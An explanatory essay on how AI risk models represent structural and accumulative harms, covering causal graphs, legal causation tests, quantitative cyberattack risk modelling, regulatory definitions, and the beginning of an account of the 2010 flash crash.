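# Representing structural and accumulative AI harms without a proximate cause

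## Causal risk graphs and harms with no proximate cause

AI risk modelling is the practice of working out in advance how an AI system could cause harm. Most risk models trace a path from a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, such as a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, through a series of events to the harm itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws such pathways for six catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and a gradual loss of control over AI. In the biological weapons pathway, a malicious person uses a capable model to help build a weapon, then releases it and kills many people. The main reason for drawing a pathway is that each step is a place where someone could intervene to prevent the harm.

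Some harms can't be traced along a causal chain to an initial fault. They grow out of many small decisions, competition, or many people's reliance on the same systems. Chin calls the pathways behind these harms non-linear and recommends different tools for them. But "non-linear" covers several difficulties, and a causal graph can handle some of them well. Identifying which ones requires a few formal concepts.

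### Graphs, trees and networks

Someone goes to bed and leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove. The oil may catch fire. If it does, a smoke alarm will probably wake the household in time, but if the alarm fails, the fire will destroy the kitchen.

A causal graph of that night has four variables (stove left on, fire, alarm, burnt-out kitchen) and an arrow wherever one directly influences another. Arrows run from stove to fire, from fire to alarm, and from both fire and alarm to the kitchen. Rules called structural equations give the value of each variable from the values of the variables that point to it, for instance "the kitchen burns out if there is a fire and the alarm stays silent". The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

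An intervention is an outside action that sets one variable to a chosen value. Unlike an observation, it erases the arrows into that variable on the graph, leaving every other rule alone. Suppose a pan left on the stove catches fire one night in ten, the alarm sounds in nine fires out of ten and never without a fire, and any fire without an alarm destroys the kitchen. Someone who hears no alarm can lower their estimate of the chance of a fire from 10% to about 1%. Someone who takes the battery out of the alarm also hears nothing, but the chance of a fire is still 10%, and the chance of losing the kitchen rises from 1% to 10%. Choosing safeguards with a risk model requires reasoning about interventions.

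Engineers have two older diagrams for the same job. An event tree starts from the triggering event and branches forward. If the stove is left on, there is either a fire or no fire, and then the alarm either sounds or stays silent. Multiplying the probabilities along the worst branch, one in ten for a fire and one in ten for a silent alarm, gives 1%. A fault tree starts from the loss and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates. The kitchen burns out if there is a fire and the alarm is silent, and the alarm is silent if the battery is flat or the sensor is broken.

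A Bayesian network is an acyclic graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. In the alarm's table, the probability of sounding is 90% with a fire and zero without one. The tables fix the probability of every combination of events, so a modeller can reason forward from the state of the stove to what happens in the kitchen, or back from a silent alarm to what happened to the pan. The arrows need not be causal, since a network with the arrow running from alarm to fire could represent the same probabilities. But to predict what removing the battery would do, the modeller has to read the arrows as causal.

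All these diagrams leave out feedback, where a change eventually affects its own source. A standard way to include it is to date the variables, so that Monday's prices affect Tuesday's orders, and Tuesday's orders affect Wednesday's prices. The graph stays acyclic, but it needs a copy of every variable for each time step.

### Proximate cause and the but-for test

The but-for test counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. For a kitchen fire, leaving the stove on passes the test, but so do the invention of cooking oil and the birth of the cook. Lawyers therefore add a second filter, proximate cause, which singles out the event or act, here leaving the stove on, that is close enough to the harm and important enough to it to be called its cause.

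The but-for test also excludes some genuine causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, calls the test "painfully inadequate" as a general definition, but notes that many legal texts officially endorse it.

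Causal tests of this kind have also appeared in AI policy. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, which set rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". The first half of that phrase requires something like a proximate cause, and the second half is the but-for test. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected to both because several models might each stay below the threshold for catastrophe but together exceed it, and AI might help bring on a war by setting off an arms race, without any model directly causing the war. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, but the objection applies to any definition with the same requirements.

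### Structural, accumulative and systemic

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the dynamics between several people, organisations or AI systems, and "which would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by correcting the alignment or safety controls of one system. Under this definition, no single actor or system is a but-for cause of the harm. The paper sets structural risks aside because they often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a single developer to address.

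The part about dynamics requires the risk to come from incentives and interactions among the actors. The counterfactual part alone would also cover two strangers who happen to poison the same well on the same night, which nobody would call structural.

A harder case is a race in which several developers are hurrying to release a product, and the first to ship it ships a dangerous fault. Had that firm waited, a rival would have shipped the same fault a week later. Under DeepMind's wording the harm is structural, since changing one firm's behaviour only changes the date. But as in the example of the rock and the bottle, the first firm did cause the harm that actually happened, and may well deserve blame for it. The counterfactual definition therefore differs from a looser idea often associated with it, that structural harms are nobody's fault. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author,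 expressed the looser idea in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, where Shah said the word "structural" suggests that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". The counterfactual definition is more useful because an analyst can apply it without first settling who was to blame.

Accumulative harm builds up from many contributions, each small or acceptable by itself. The term describes how a harm grows, while "structural" describes why correcting one actor would not help. A single recommendation system that nudges millions of users slightly every day could do accumulative harm that isn't structural, because the company that runs it could end the harm by changing that system. The harm from racing developers is structural, but it is neither small nor gradual. Many harms are both structural and accumulative, including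 the one Kasirzadeh worries about, in which automation across many domains adds up to a catastrophe that no single system threatened to cause.

Systemic risk is mostly a matter of scale, but definitions vary. In finance it usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through interconnected failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The EU AI Act ties it to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and to effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". A systemic risk under the Act can still have an identifiable perpetrator, since the Act's examples include cyberattacks and chemical weapons. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and concluded that such risks rarely have a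 single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. The review catalogued other researchers' claims without assessing their plausibility.

### Seven hundred contributors

Suppose 1,000 law firms are each deciding whether to stop training junior lawyers because software now drafts the documents that juniors used to draft. If at least 600 firms stop, a shortage of experienced lawyers will follow years later. In this example, 700 firms stop.

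None of the thousand firms passes the but-for test, because the harm would have happened whatever any one firm did. If one of the 700 firms that stopped training had continued, 699 would still have stopped, which is well over 600. The 300 firms that kept their trainees made no difference either.

The causal graph has no trouble at all. Give each firm a variable X that equals 1 if the firm stops training and 0 if it does not, and draw an arrow from each of the 1,000 variables to the shortage H. The rule for H is:

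H = 1 if X₁ + X₂ + … + X₁₀₀₀ ≥ 600, and otherwise H = 0.

That represents the harm exactly, because it gives the right answer for every possible combination of choices, including those that never occurred. But a test that varies one arrow at a time fails here.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually obtained and were together enough for the harm, and the set would not be enough without it. Any firm that stopped can be grouped with 599 others that stopped. Those 600 are enough for the shortage whatever the remaining 400 do, but the 599 without that firm are not enough by themselves. Each of the 700 firms that stopped is therefore a cause, and none of the other 300 is. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that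 the NESS test looks formal but never defines "sufficient". Beckers defines it using the structural equations: a set of values is sufficient if the rule for the harm returns the harm whatever values the other variables take. When that rule is a simple count, the definition settles which sets are sufficient.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives a counterfactual account of actual causation, which concerns whether a particular event caused a particular outcome, not general truths such as "smoking causes cancer". The cause and effect must both have happened, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The main condition relaxes the but-for test by requiring that the effect depend on the cause in some contingency, which may differ from what happened. Further restrictions keep Billy's rock from counting as a cause. For the law firms, the contingency is one in which 100 of the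 other 699 had kept their trainees. Exactly 600 firms then stop, and each of them is decisive, so each of the 700 is a cause.

Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition is stricter about contingencies, letting the analyst hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Under that rule, no single firm is a cause of the shortage. Preventing it would take at least 101 firms continuing to train, which would bring the count down to 599. Any 101 of the 700 firms therefore form a cause together, and each firm is "part of a cause". There are roughly 10¹²⁴ such groups, too many to list. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts. The revised definition is also useful in practice because it gives the minimum number of firms, 101, that someone would have had to persuade to continue training to prevent the shortage.

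Calling all 700 firms causes does not show how much each one mattered. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause alone. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In an election won 1001–0, each voter's responsibility is 1/501. For the law firms, N is 100, so each of the 700 has a responsibility of 1/101.

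With n contributors and a threshold of k, the figure is 1/(n − k + 1). If exactly 600 firms had stopped, each would bear a responsibility of 1; if all 1,000 had stopped, each would bear 1/401. Each firm's responsibility falls as more firms join in, although the harm gets harder to prevent. The figures are not shares, since those for the 700 firms add up to nearly 7. Halpern warns that degree of responsibility does not act like probability, calls the definition "admittedly" naive, and mentions a variant that halves the figure with every change needed. On that variant, each law firm's responsibility would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or less than one part in 10³⁰. Because two reasonable conventions give such different figures, the number is no basis for dividing up damages.

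The measure also doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility an actor should have expected to bear given its beliefs at the time. A firm that had good reason to think it was the only one to give up training would bear very little blame.

Real contributors are rarely equal, and when they are unequal, who counts as a cause can depend on the definition. Halpern describes two companies that dump pollutant into a river, 100 kilograms from company A and 60 from company B, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company passes the but-for test. If it takes 50, neither does, and under the revised definition the two together are the cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the revised definition. Under the earlier versions B is also a cause, provided that A could have dumped some intermediate amount, between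 21 and 79 kilograms, rather than only 0 or 100. Halpern says that the right answer is unclear and that the law would typically want to hold B a contributor. The same difficulty would arise with one large AI supplier and many small ones.

### Three questions

We can ask the same three questions about a cyberattack, a market crash or a gradual shift of decisions from people to machines: whether a graph can represent the harm, whether anyone can quantify it, and whether the graph shows where to intervene. Answering yes to one does not imply yes to another, as the case of the law firms shows.

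A causal graph can represent the harm in this example, but the example generously assumes that the threshold is sharp, every firm counts the same, and no firm reacts to the others. If firms stop training partly because their rivals have, there is feedback, and the simple fan of 1,000 arrows is no longer correct.

Assigning probabilities is harder. The full probability table for the shortage would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, but the counting rule makes it unnecessary to write them out, and the arithmetic is easy if the firms decide independently. When each firm has a 55% chance of stopping, the chance of a shortage is under one in a thousand. When each has a 65% chance, a shortage is almost certain. The forecast therefore depends on a quantity that few people could estimate to within ten points in advance. It depends even more on whether the firms decide independently. Suppose a common cause, meaning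 one factor that makes apparently separate failures happen together, is equally likely to raise every firm's chance to 65% or lower it to 45%. The average is still 55%, but the chance of a shortage is now about one in two. A modeller who had every firm's average probability right but assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

The graph as drawn gives almost no help in deciding where to intervene, because each of its 1,000 arrows leads back to a firm that could not have prevented the harm by changing its own decision. Suppose we add a variable for pressure from clients who refuse to pay for trainees' time, with an arrow to every firm, and that only 200 firms would have stopped without this pressure. The pressure then passes the but-for test. Halpern illustrates the general point with lung cancer, since nobody can conclude that smoking was a cause from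 a model with no variable for smoking. Some harms may seem to have no cause to single out only because the model is missing a variable. Client pressure is not quite a proximate cause in the legal sense, since it is nobody's particular act, but a regulator or professional body could try to address it.

Researchers use three approaches to study these questions about AI harms. One is quantitative risk modeling, which breaks a pathway into steps and assigns each a probability or a range, often in a Bayesian network. For example, one model divides an AI-assisted cyberattack into six steps. These models are best at quantifying risk, provided that someone can supply the estimates and the steps follow one another.

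Systems safety is an engineering tradition that treats an accident as a failure of control over a whole system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Its best-known tools are Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, and STPA, the hazard analysis method built on it. Chin recommends STPA, among other methods, for non-linear pathways.

Structural-risk arguments start from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk to the usual categories of accidents and misuse. Such arguments are useful for finding variables that other risk diagrams omit, but they seldom include numbers.

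## Modelling an AI-assisted cyberattack from capability to damage

Criminal hacking suits the pathway method better than almost any other AI risk. Somebody chooses to attack, the attack goes through stages that have to succeed in turn, and the victim can usually estimate the damage in dollars. Governments and security companies have also spent years collecting data on it. Any difficulty the method has here will be worse for harms that have no attacker.

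*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) treats risk as the product of three quantities: how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse, it splits the first quantity into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year.

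In an invented example, fifty criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of cyberattack four times a year. An attack has three steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and a successful attack costs the victim $2 million. Then the groups get access to a capable AI model. A few more groups join in, each group makes more attempts, and every step gets a little easier.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
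|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 2 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million | 1 |
| Expected damage per year | $24 million | $86.4 million | 3.6 |

No step improves by more than ten percentage points, but expected damage rises by a factor of 3.6 because the improvements multiply. An analyst who looked at only one of these changes would probably not have been very worried.

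### From scenario to simulation

The modeller works in six stages, starting with the choice of scenarios. Each scenario combines an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). The categories that Murray and colleagues suggest allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cybercrime and espionage in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favoured attacks with a track record, dropped implausible pairings such as hobbyists attacking power grids, and kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a difference. The nine remaining scenarios cover phishing by amateurs, data theft, denial of service, ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. Ransomware and sabotage each appear twice, once with small targets and once with large ones, to test whether AI lets attackers go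 after better-defended victims.

The cyber study takes the steps in its event sequence from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. Each of the nine models includes only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. An attacker has to succeed at all of them, so the probabilities of success are multiplied. Where either of two techniques would be enough and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that both fail. For example, if two independent techniques have a 0.3 and a 0.2 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44.

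Splitting an attack into narrower steps makes each step easier for experts to estimate and for a modeller to match with a test of AI ability. But each split leaves out some routes that an attacker might take. Experts may also picture different routes, in which case the product of their estimates doesn't describe any attack that could happen.

In the third stage, Murray and colleagues estimate values for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They drew these numbers from incident reports, government agencies, police forces and security companies, and a specialist reviewed each model. To test this kind of review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer. The data also have gaps that no reviewer can fill,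 because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks.

The team used two benchmarks as indicators of AI capability in the model: Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked five from each. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people, which phishing depends on. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new AI model.

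Experts then answer a hypothetical question for each step. If this task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve, and the attackers had full use of that system, how likely would they be to succeed? Similar questions cover the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again.

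Getting estimates from experts is a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and the model of ransomware against small firms alone required 50 estimates from each of them per round. The team used experts for only one scenario. For the other eight, it instead instructed the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists.

The last stage combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from the range an expert thought plausible, multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss, and repeats this many times. The modeller can use the resulting spread of losses to estimate, for example, the probability that the annual loss will exceed $1 billion. Each repetition uses only one expert's estimates, so a pessimistic expert's estimate of the number of attackers is never multiplied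 by an optimistic expert's estimate of damage.

The width of an expert's range matters as well as the best guess. For quantities such as damage, the team fits a curve whose mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6,

where m is the best guess, and a and b are the ends of the curve. If the damage per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $9 million, the mean is $3 million. In the invented example, that raises the expected loss without AI from $24 million to $36 million, although nobody's best guess has changed.

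### Results of the nine models

With AI systems as capable as the best of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still when the team assumed an AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. At the October 2025 level, expected losses from phishing by amateurs rose the most, because the AI estimators judged that existing systems were already good at personalising emails and gathering information about targets. Current systems are well ahead of that level, so the lower setting is out of date.

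In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. Estimators asked about AI thought that the tools of the time would sometimes mislead or hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline range for damage is the lopsided one above, with a mean of $3 million, and an estimator asked about AI keeps the best guess of $2 million but gives a range of $1 million to $3 million. The mean falls to $2 million, so AI appears to cut losses by a third. That part of the fall is an artefact of the narrower, symmetrical range and isn't evidence about how AI affects espionage.

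The team also measured how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. They used Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its factors by averaging each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could be added. In a model that only multiplies, this means comparing the logarithms of the multipliers. In the invented example, the better chance of success accounts for 54% of the increase, the extra attempts for 32% and the extra groups for 14%. Across the nine real models, no factor was consistently the most important, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The estimators thought that limited infrastructure and the risk of police attention would hold attackers back. AI also did not consistently favour weak attackers over strong ones, as the common worry that it makes novices dangerous might suggest it would.

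The evidence on whether AI lets attackers target larger victims is mixed. The models showed little sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities grew more slowly than those on small ones.

In the one scenario with both human and AI estimates, the AI estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' increase in total risk was much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. The AI estimators also sometimes predicted that a more capable system would help attackers less than a weaker one, which is inconsistent with the prompt's description of the more capable system as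 able to do everything the weaker one can. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

Murray and colleagues are clearly right to advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The ranking of attack steps and factors is more useful, but for eight scenarios even the ranking depends on estimators that disagree with people most about quantities, which are multiplied directly into the result. The best argument for publishing numbers anyway is that a critic can point to the estimate they reject, which they can't do with a statement that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime.

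### What the multiplication assumes

Treating an attack as a series of steps that each succeed or fail implies that a failed attack costs the victim nothing. In the invented example without AI, 40 of the 200 attempts reach the last step and 28 fail there. If cleaning up after each of these 28 failures costs the victim $250,000, the yearly loss rises by $7 million, or nearly a third.

Each model also has to stop at some step. One of the nine covers criminals who break into companies and sell the stolen passwords. A significant part of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords in another attack. The team modelled the sellers in detail but only approximated what the buyers do, and they suggest that future work could link several models into a chain. That chain would soon branch, though, because the buyers might have many different purposes.

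A subtler problem is that the steps may not be independent, because a group's skill affects its chance of success at every step. Suppose half the groups are skilled, with chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 at the three steps, while the other half have chances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, but the skilled groups succeed in 28% of their attempts and the unskilled in 0.2%. Overall, 14.1% of attempts succeed and the expected loss is $56.4 million. Multiplying the averages gives less than half of that.

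The cyber study deals with this by asking experts for the probability of success at each step, given success at the one before. In this example, 80% of the attackers who get past the first step are skilled. The correct conditional probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.58 and about 0.49, which multiply to 14.1%. The method works as long as experts consider only the attackers who have reached the step in question, for all 50 estimates.

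Murray and colleagues don't model links between the larger factors. They acknowledge leaving out how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more of them. If the doubled success rate in the example drew in 90 groups instead of 60, the expected loss with AI would be $129.6 million.

Finally, the calculation leaves out new defences. The cyber study justifies this on the ground that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders used AI to bring the three probabilities back to their old values, the expected loss would be $43.2 million, half the forecast, and all of the remaining increase would come from the greater number of attacks.

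When success attracts more attackers or losses prompt defenders to respond, one year's outcome changes the next year's inputs. Murray and colleagues defend a static model, which leaves out this feedback, partly because it looks only one year ahead. That is reasonable for an annual estimate of ransomware losses that is updated as the facts change, but it would be a weak reason to use a static model for a harm that takes a decade to build up.

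### Adding defences to the graph

The models in the cyber study are simple Bayesian networks where benchmark scores feed into the attack steps and the other factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader kind of network that also includes defences. The aim is to let developers and regulators tell when an AI system has pushed a risk past an agreed limit. Companies' current limits mostly consist of phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and a yes-or-no judgement.

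Their example is phishing. Some variables describe the attack, such as how well an AI system writes, and others describe defences, such as email filtering. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues cite evidence for such a network from an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of fully automated, personalised phishing messages. They clicked on the same share of messages written by human experts, but only 12% of ordinary phishing messages. In the same experiment, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

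Multiplying the 54% by the 2.75% that escape detection gives a success rate of about 1.5%, well below what ordinary phishing achieved without the filter. A model that left out the filter would therefore get the direction of the change wrong, at least for organisations that use one. This calculation assumes that the messages that escape detection are no more persuasive than the rest, but they could well be more persuasive. A network can represent that dependence with an extra arrow, but someone then has to estimate its strength.

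Jackson and colleagues didn't calculate a risk for their phishing network. They found plenty of information in scattered reports but no standard way to turn AI test results into probabilities. Their network therefore describes the problem more fully than those in the cyber study, but is much less complete as a calculation.

Another difficulty is that the probability tables grow exponentially with the number of causes, unless a simple rule can replace them, as with the law firms. Feedback loops are a further problem, which more data won't solve. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the same researchers, acknowledges that standard Bayesian networks "cannot directly represent recursive feedback loops without additional extensions". If successful phishing leads a company to train its staff, and the training makes phishing less successful,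 the arrows form a circle, and the modeller has to use separate variables for each point in time.

### Assessing a wider range of hazards

Other researchers have accepted less precision to cover more risks. Chin's pathways, for instance, describe causal steps in words and classify each risk along seven dimensions, including intent and linearity, but assign no probabilities.

Wisakanto and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) builds on a method developed in the nuclear industry, where a landmark 1975 study of American reactors split possible accidents into smaller events and combined their probabilities. The method works best when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system, so the paper has the assessor work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and which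 parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces pathways forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms, then places each scenario in bands for likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude.

For likelihood, as Murray and colleagues summarise the framework, the assessor multiplies three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it).

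The framework also includes "propagation operators", which are ways that a hazard can spread or grow as it develops into a harm. They include accumulation, compounding and exploitation by an adversary. Nothing in the cyber models comes as close to naming accumulative harm. But none of the formula's three terms represents accumulation, so an assessor who expects many small harms to pile up has to judge how far that should raise the band.

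Calculating accumulation would require at least two more numbers: how much each contribution adds and how quickly its effect fades. Suppose that 1,000 contributions each add one unit of harm. If the harm is permanent, the total reaches 1,000. If 5% of the existing total fades before each new contribution arrives, the total never exceeds 20. The framework has some value as a prompt to think about accumulation, but its formula cannot distinguish between these two cases, even though their totals differ by a factor of 50.

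Touzet and colleagues' *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to Murray's two papers, draws on five safety-critical industries and recommends that developers offer firm guarantees against events that nobody would accept and use probabilities for the rest. This would reduce reliance on estimates for the worst outcomes, where data are thinnest. However, a firm guarantee requires a clear description of the event to be ruled out. "No AI system shall launch this kind of attack" is clear enough, but it would be much harder to write an equivalent for a slow decline in human skill.

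### How far the modellers think their methods reach

Murray and colleagues designed their method for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, but think the others share the features it needs: an actor, an event that breaks down into steps, and a measurable harm. They do not claim that it works for diffuse risks, such as labour market disruption, where harm spreads gradually through knock-on effects.

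The law firm case does not fit this model. The shortage of experienced lawyers is measurable, and each firm is an actor of a sort, but the model also needs a number of attempts and a success rate, and no firm is trying to cause a shortage. Each firm stops training juniors, and the harm depends on how many others do the same. An analyst could treat the whole episode as one event and estimate its probability, but that would remove the separate steps, which show where to intervene.

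*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out of a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto. It is useful because people who build risk models describe the models' flaws. Like Murray's method, it concentrates on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias.

Even there, Jackson and colleagues describe most current models as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. They think models could feasibly include change over time, or rules for how defenders respond, but each addition means more quantities to estimate. The alternatives are to keep models simple and update them often, or to simulate a population of attackers and defenders who react to each other. Some participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up by any of these methods.

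The workshop paper also points out that most models treat their quantities as unrelated, although five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software will probably be good at hiding it too, so the chances of success at several steps should rise together. Conditioning every step on a benchmark score, as the cyber study does, captures some of this correlation. Modelling the rest explicitly may not help, because the correlations are uncertain and including them can add more error than it removes.

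Incomplete coverage may be the most serious problem for anyone who wants to declare an AI system safe. Nine scenarios cover a small part of what attackers could do, so their combined losses are something like a lower bound on the total. A lower bound can show that a risk is already too high and help in choosing between safeguards, but it cannot show that the risk is acceptably low. The estimates are also weak on rare disasters, because Murray and colleagues ask experts about average values rather than the worst attack in a hundred years. They advise modelling such extremes separately.

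The models are also hard to check against reality because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts where possible, for example by comparing a model's estimate for one step with the results of a trial in which novices attempt that step with and without AI. They also recommend building several models on different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but both indicate that one safeguard would do more good than another, which is enough for many decisions.

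### What the law asks developers to model

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must model and estimate these risks, and look for other systemic risks their models might pose. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers don't agree on what they are. A developer modelling cyberattacks could at least follow a published example, but one that identified a diffuse risk outside the four would have much less guidance.

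California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also be of a listed kind. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes most attacks in which criminals use AI as a tool.

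The single-incident rule makes the definition a poor match even for the cyber models. Their main output is the expected damage from many attacks over a year, whereas SB 53 concerns the chance that one attack will be enormous, and these models estimate such extremes worst. The rule also excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If AI systems acting alone carried out 600 unconnected attacks in a year, each costing $2 million, the damage would total $1.2 billion. A model of the kind Murray and colleagues build could represent all of that damage, but each attack would fall far below the statute's threshold.

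## The 2010 flash crash and feedback between trading programs

The cyber models leave out feedback partly because they cover only one year, but some feedback takes seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 1,000 points, temporarily wiping out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to Reuters (2020). The flash crash is unusually well documented because exchanges keep detailed trading records, but researchers still disagree about what set it off.

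### From the first sale to the recovery

The official account of the crash is a joint report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It was based partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), who had access to confidential trading records. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

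Bad economic news from Europe had already made prices volatile that afternoon, and sellers were having trouble finding buyers. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program's target rate was 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

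At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and immediately sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, also bought contracts but soon resold them, often to one another. This reselling raised the trading volume without adding lasting buyers, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster.

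By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which owns the exchange, described a fall of 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Sales of only 1,100 contracts, by several different sellers, caused the fall.

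At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise. The E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4% over the next 23.

Many shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, and these orders reached a market with very few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 300 securities traded at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, in more than 20,000 trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

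### What the trading records show

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 E-mini accounts by how they traded. Sixteen high-frequency accounts did 29% of the trading on 6 May. Another 179 accounts, classified as market makers, also bought and sold all day while holding little, but traded much less often.

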